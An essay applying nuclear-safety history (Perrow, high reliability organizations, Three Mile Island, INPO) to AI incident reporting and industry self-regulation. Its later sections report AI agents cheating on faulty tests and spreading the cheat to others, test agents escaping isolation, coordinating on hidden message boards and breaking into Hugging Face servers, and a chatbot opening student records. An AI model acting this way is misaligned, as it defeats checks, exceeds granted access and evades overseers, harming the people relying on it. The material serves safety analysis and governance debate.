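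Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argued in 2009 that both Perrow and his critics had confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. A system can cause harm even when all its parts are reliable. The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its leg sensors had probably sent a brief signal as the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they might, and that the software had registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

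Installing a second copy of such a part would not help, so Leveson's group shared Perrow's doubts about redundancy. They disagreed that this left engineers helpless, because a designer can also remove a hazard or limit the damage it can do. Perrow accepted that redesign had made air traffic control simpler and safer. He thought redesign could do less for reactors, since decay heat falls on the same timetable in every power reactor. The heat does fall that way, but designers can change how long a plant copes with it unaided. Westinghouse designed its later AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

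### Can an organization be both strict and flexible?

Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organizations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. These high reliability organizations included two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and several nuclear plants. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes their findings. Such organizations study near misses and treat a quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They keep a small group of people who understand the whole current situation. Their teams practice improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

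*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how the organizations combined local discretion with central control, which are thought to conflict. People made decisions locally but shared the same goals, training and culture. A junior sailor who stops a landing, for example, uses personal judgment to apply rules that the whole crew has learned.

Perrow answered partly that some of these systems were less complex or less tightly coupled than a reactor, so their success did not contradict him. His theory also allows for long safe periods, because it concerns what happens eventually. Whether an accident is likely within the working life of a group of reactors depends on the rate. If the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 for each year that a reactor runs, a hundred reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least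 one accident is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^4,000, or about 33 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 98 percent. At either rate there would be an accident if the reactors ran forever, but at the lower rate there would probably not be one in those 40 years.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools. In this account, an accident may be inevitable, but over a period so long that it makes no practical difference. Organizations also drift away from written procedures as people find quicker ways to work. On this view, the high reliability researchers describe an organization that is still resisting the drift, while Perrow describes what happens when an emergency strikes one that has drifted too far.

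The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls in the records, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the high reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off alarms at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun.

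Another case supports Perrow's point about safety devices. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that commanders could tell a broken radar link from a Soviet attack. In 1968 the bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Sagan argued that if it had hit the radar station, the loss of both might have looked like a Soviet attack.

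Sagan concluded that the evidence fit Perrow's theory better, and that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning as much as it should have. His cases are strong evidence that unforeseen interactions happen even in disciplined organizations, but weaker evidence that disaster must follow, because someone or something stopped each one before it led to nuclear war.

### Was the 1979 accident inevitable?

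The Kemeny Commission concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable" given the deficiencies it had found in training, procedures, equipment and management. The Rogovin inquiry called the accident avoidable. These verdicts are compatible, because an accident was inevitable only if the deficiencies remained, and correcting them could have prevented it.

Perrow, by contrast, wrote that the accident "was not a preventable one," because the plant's structure would have produced a similar accident even without the deficiencies. The Commission's finding supports reform, but Perrow concluded in 1984 that the country should give up nuclear power.

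The Commission's conditional verdict has the most support. An earlier event had revealed the same combination of failures, and leaving one injection pump at full flow would have kept the core covered. In 1981 Perrow expected about another sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at US plants within five years. No other US commercial power reactor has melted down since, but that does not refute his forecast, which included near accidents.

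### Normal accidents in AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that AI might be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power, because many AI systems act very fast and reach decisions in ways people can't see. Repeating Perrow's warning about safety devices, he wrote that self-monitoring software and automatic tripwires can fail unnoticed or lead operators to trust a system too much. He made an exception for uses such as sentencing, where slow human institutions carry out the decisions and have time to catch mistakes.

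In the same year, Dietterich drew on the high reliability researchers instead, and argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. When police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, they got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Officers at a public event could check each alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect with the same software in a body camera could not. Critch and Krueger hoped that researchers might someday turn the high reliability findings into quantitative principles for AI.

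Bianchi and colleagues judged in 2023 that AI was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and suggested measures such as requiring the user to confirm an action on screen before a car's language model could carry it out.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite Perrow for the idea that failure is normal system behavior. But they call it a misconception that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people usually knew of the hazards but had social, political or economic reasons not to act. Their view is therefore closer to Hopkins's than to Perrow's. Following Leveson, they also warn that a model's good score on a safety test does not make the system around it safe.

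AI agents now often work in teams and build on one another's output, so the links that Bianchi's group expected exist. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how readily a fault spreads through them. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. He instructed them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In the model he used most, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

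Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds, even though the record marked nothing as accepted.

This is coupling, but looser than a reactor's. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 and 32 percent. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. Engineers can also restart an agent or cut it off from a shared record, but they cannot switch off the heat in a reactor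 core.

But intervention worked badly once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat was unmarked. The experiments do not show how often a normal accident would occur, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They also tested how one known fault spreads by imitation, whereas a normal accident involves several faults combining in a way that nobody foresaw.

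The results also bear on Perrow's doubt about redundancy, since developers often add filters and automated reviewers to a model as further layers of protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Adding a second warning worked much better. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Perrow was right that an extra safeguard can help less than expected because of how it interacts with the rest of the system, but the warnings show that this doesn't always happen.

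### Harm without an accident

Perrow's theory concerns systems that fail to do what their designers intended because several things went wrong at once. An AI system could also do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which Williams and Yampolskiy treat as a separate risk. Their example is a program that learns to get an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its environment. The program has not malfunctioned, because it is doing what its designers specified.

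Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety covers part of this, since a system can cause harm even when all its parts work. But the Mars lander had no goal that would have led it to resist correction. A capable AI agent with the wrong goal might work around the people trying to correct it. Looser coupling would give those people more time to notice the problem, and a simpler design might make it easier to see, but neither would change the agent's goal.

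## Ignored warnings and the oversight built afterwards

A less harmful event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 was a very close precursor to the Three Mile Island accident, showing how a serious accident could happen. It prompted an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, to propose a new rule for emergency injection, but the rule never reached the operators.

The Kemeny Commission blamed a lack of "closure". It found that the industry and the NRC often raised important safety questions and studied them for a while, but then left them unresolved or failed to pass on what they had learned to the people who needed it.

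### Davis-Besse and the lost memo

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost part of its feedwater, the pressure in the reactor loop rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck open. The pressurizer level climbed as steam escaped, and the operators stopped the emergency injection. After about 20 minutes, they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The fuel was unharmed, largely because the plant was new and had been running at very low power.

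| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power before shutdown | 9 percent | 97 percent |
| Decay heat just after shutdown | at most about 15 megawatts | about 160 megawatts |
| Time until someone closed the block valve | about 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Damage to the core | none | about half melted |

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who looked into the Davis-Besse event, suggested in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer guidance on injection. A colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, then took up the question and warned in a memo of February 9, 1978, that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

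Dunn proposed that operators stop the high-pressure pumps in only two situations. One was when the separate low-pressure pumps had been steadily delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could for about 10 minutes. The other was when the reactor loop was back at its normal pressure of 2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch and was no hotter than normal. An operator following Dunn's rule would have left the pumps on at Three Mile Island, because neither condition was true when Edward Frederick cut the injection. The pressure was still hundreds of pounds per square inch below normal.

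The memo stalled between two departments. Donald Hallman's group, which advised utilities on running their plants, worried that the rule could make operators fill the pressurizer completely, against their training. In August 1978 Hallman asked Bruce Karrasch, who managed another engineering group, to settle the question. Hallman still had no clear answer when the accident happened, and the company had sent out no new instructions. The Commission concluded that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding the warning.

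Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, had written a report questioning how operators would respond to a misleading pressurizer level during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year and took them to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditing agency reviewed eight investigations, notes that the NRC had long known about many of the deficiencies but had not considered most of them important.

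Perrow's defense is that only hindsight picks out the report that matters. That applies better to the NRC's thousands of routine reports than to Dunn's memo, which described the mistake, the consequence and the remedy. But even routine reports could be searched for warnings. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, or fewer than 1 in 100, though knowing about Three Mile Island must have helped them. The NRC has continued this work, and now counts an event as a precursor if it left at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage.

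### What the NRC changed

The Rogovin inquiry concluded that the main problem in reactor safety was management rather than hardware. It described the NRC as unmanaged rather than badly managed. Five commissioners shared authority, the staff concentrated on licensing new plants, and nobody systematically studied how the existing ones were running. The inquiry recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator and creating an independent board to oversee safety. It also called for better training and control rooms, more use of risk calculations, workable evacuation plans, and new reactors built farther from cities.

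The Kemeny Commission had also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. The changes at the plants went further. The NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force had called for changes in basic safety policy as well as in equipment, and in May 1980 the agency issued an Action Plan that drew on the investigations of the accident.

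Many of the requirements imposed after the accident addressed specific failures of March 28. Plants had to install an indicator that showed the relief valve's actual position, a meter that showed how close the reactor's water was to boiling, and instruments to detect when the core was losing cooling. Every shift needed an adviser with engineering training. Under the old emergency procedures, operators had to work out which accident they were in before they could respond, a problem Craig Faust had described to Congress. Utilities rewrote the procedures so that operators could respond directly to symptoms such as low pressure.

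The plan required each utility to review experience from its own and other plants and pass the lessons to its operators. The NRC also set up an office to analyze operating data and chose Michelson as its first director.

### How INPO works

The utilities founded INPO in December 1979. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and comparing what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports confidential, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting. Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance from the utilities' own mutual insurer.

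The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies that competed for investors and public trust would accept this. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another bad accident anywhere could end the whole industry, so each had a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. They also had a financial stake, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the private insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now about $158 million, which would raise roughly $15 billion across the US fleet.

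Rees also found that peer pressure needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

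The absence of another US meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks, because one accident is not enough to estimate the earlier rate reliably. US reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before the accident and have run for roughly 4,500 since. At one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, about 11 more would have been expected, and having none would have been extremely unlikely. But if the true rate was always one per 4,000 reactor-years, the industry had about a 10 percent chance of an accident by 1979 and about a one-in-three chance of none afterwards, even without any improvement.

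Smaller events are common enough to count, and by the NRC's figures, significant events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. Plants produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect and credited its work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice.

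INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC's new requirements arrived at the same time. Operators also gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the sale of plants to larger operators were associated with a 10 percent rise in operating performance. A plant can also run steadily while a hazard grows, so output measures reliability rather than safety.

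In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without either INPO or the NRC catching it. INPO probably improved safety, given how closely it looked at daily operations, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

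INPO's influence over the industry may now be weakening. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join within the year, three left the possibility open, and four gave no answer. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own oversight of very small reactors. The NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a company that stays outside INPO and has never run a reactor.

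### Reporting near misses in AI

The nearest AI equivalent to the Dunn memo comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

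The agents had been leaving notes for one another since May 12 in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed.

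OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of this response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. By July 8 the agents had built another board, and three days later they were running code at Hugging Face. This was a failure of closure inside one company, because people had seen the problem but the people deciding whether to restart the tests didn't have that information.

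August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, uses the incident to argue for compulsory reporting. August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. Engineers fixed it but kept no official record of the problem. The European Union's AI Act would not have required a report, because the chatbot was not a high-risk system and a near miss without harm is not a "serious incident". August wants developers to register their most advanced models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products.

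The audits matter most in cases like OpenAI's, where the early signs appeared in testing and had not yet hurt anyone. Outsiders now depend heavily on what a company chooses to disclose. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki to coordinate.

The best objection is that reporting an incident doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The NRC knew about the Davis-Besse incident, but it also knew about 3,000 other events a year. August writes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so an agency that only collected reports would have the NRC's problem on a larger scale. It would also need analysts to identify the precursors of serious accidents and the authority to demand an answer to each. Deciding what to report is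 also harder for AI than for nuclear power because, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, models can show unexpected abilities after release and cause kinds of incident that nobody had listed.

Mandatory reporting may also make people less candid. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* argues that aviation got people to disclose mistakes by earning their trust. The pilot who wrote it once reported straying into restricted airspace after mishearing a controller. Aviation's reporting system is voluntary and confidential, and NASA runs it instead of the agency that punishes pilots. The nuclear industry uses both approaches. The law requires plants to report certain events to the NRC, and they share much more with one another through INPO. AI developers could do the same, with a legal deadline for reporting escapes and intrusions and a confidential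 channel for other incidents.

### An INPO for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies coordinate on safety. They argued that voluntary programs could be useful because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj also presented the nuclear industry as a model and called the largest AI companies hostages of one another.

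The phrase covers two situations, though. Rees's utilities were hostages because one company's accident would hurt them all, so each wanted the others to be careful. Bhardwaj also means a race, in which one company's recklessness pushes the others to be reckless too. The first situation encourages companies to inspect each other, while the second puts a company that slows down for safety at a disadvantage.

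AI companies face more obstacles to cooperating on safety than the utilities did. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, and a plant manager who shared a fix with a utility in another state lost no customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes every AI developer pay for one developer's disaster, and an agreement to delay risky models could expose the companies to antitrust claims. Their shared reputation might still give them a reason to cooperate, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But the race continued after the Hugging Face breach, even when Anthropic and Meta later disclosed intrusions by their own models.

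Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, therefore proposes self-regulation under government supervision. His model is FINRA, the body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Congress would require large AI developers to join the Frontier Model Forum and would create an agency to oversee it. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them. If a company skipped the required tests, the Forum could fine it or suspend the model. Because the law would require the companies to cooperate, it would protect them from antitrust claims, and no member could gain by undercutting the others on safety.

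Thomas is skeptical of relying on insurance and points out that private nuclear insurers offer only $500 million in cover. He says the government provides the next layer, but under Price-Anderson the reactor owners do. That layer is the part of the nuclear system that gives each owner a direct financial interest in the others' safety, and his plan has nothing like it.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000, and each would be rich and politically powerful. Thomas concedes that this concentrates power, and would rely on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to step in. A US law would also not cover developers that operate entirely abroad. But INPO's record is evidence for his version over a purely voluntary one. INPO's members shared liability and competed little with each other, and the NRC backed it, yet it struggled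 to get Peach Bottom to change until the NRC shut the plant down.

### Would one accident stifle the technology?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power and fear the reaction to an accident more than the accident. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the precaution that held back nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime, and argued that slowing AI would cost lives. In *Frontier Panic* (2026), written after the Hugging Face breach, Wakefield described many calls for tighter safeguards or even a halt to AI development, and wrote that AI had replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet.

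US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, so it is a poor example of a single accident stopping a thriving industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made long projects expensive, and utilities were already canceling plants.

Construction costs had also been climbing for years before the accident. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared costs excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. Among US reactors begun from about 1967 to 1972 and finished before the accident, these costs rose by about 23 percent a year. The accident can't explain this rise, although earlier safety rules may explain part of it.

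The accident did make things worse for plants under construction. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, and its new requirements forced builders to change designs and redo finished work while they paid interest on their loans. The Kemeny Commission counted 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits. Only about 50 more entered service, and some of those cost several times as much as reactors finished a decade earlier. Utilities ordered no new reactors for almost 30 years. The slump in demand might have caused much of that gap anyway, but the accident surely made a recovery harder.

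Germany is a better case for the backlash argument, since the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan led it to speed up the closure of its reactors. But INPO's founders feared a backlash as much as Andreessen does, and they responded by inspecting one another's plants. A company that expects one disaster to bring harsh rules on everyone has a good reason to accept milder rules beforehand.
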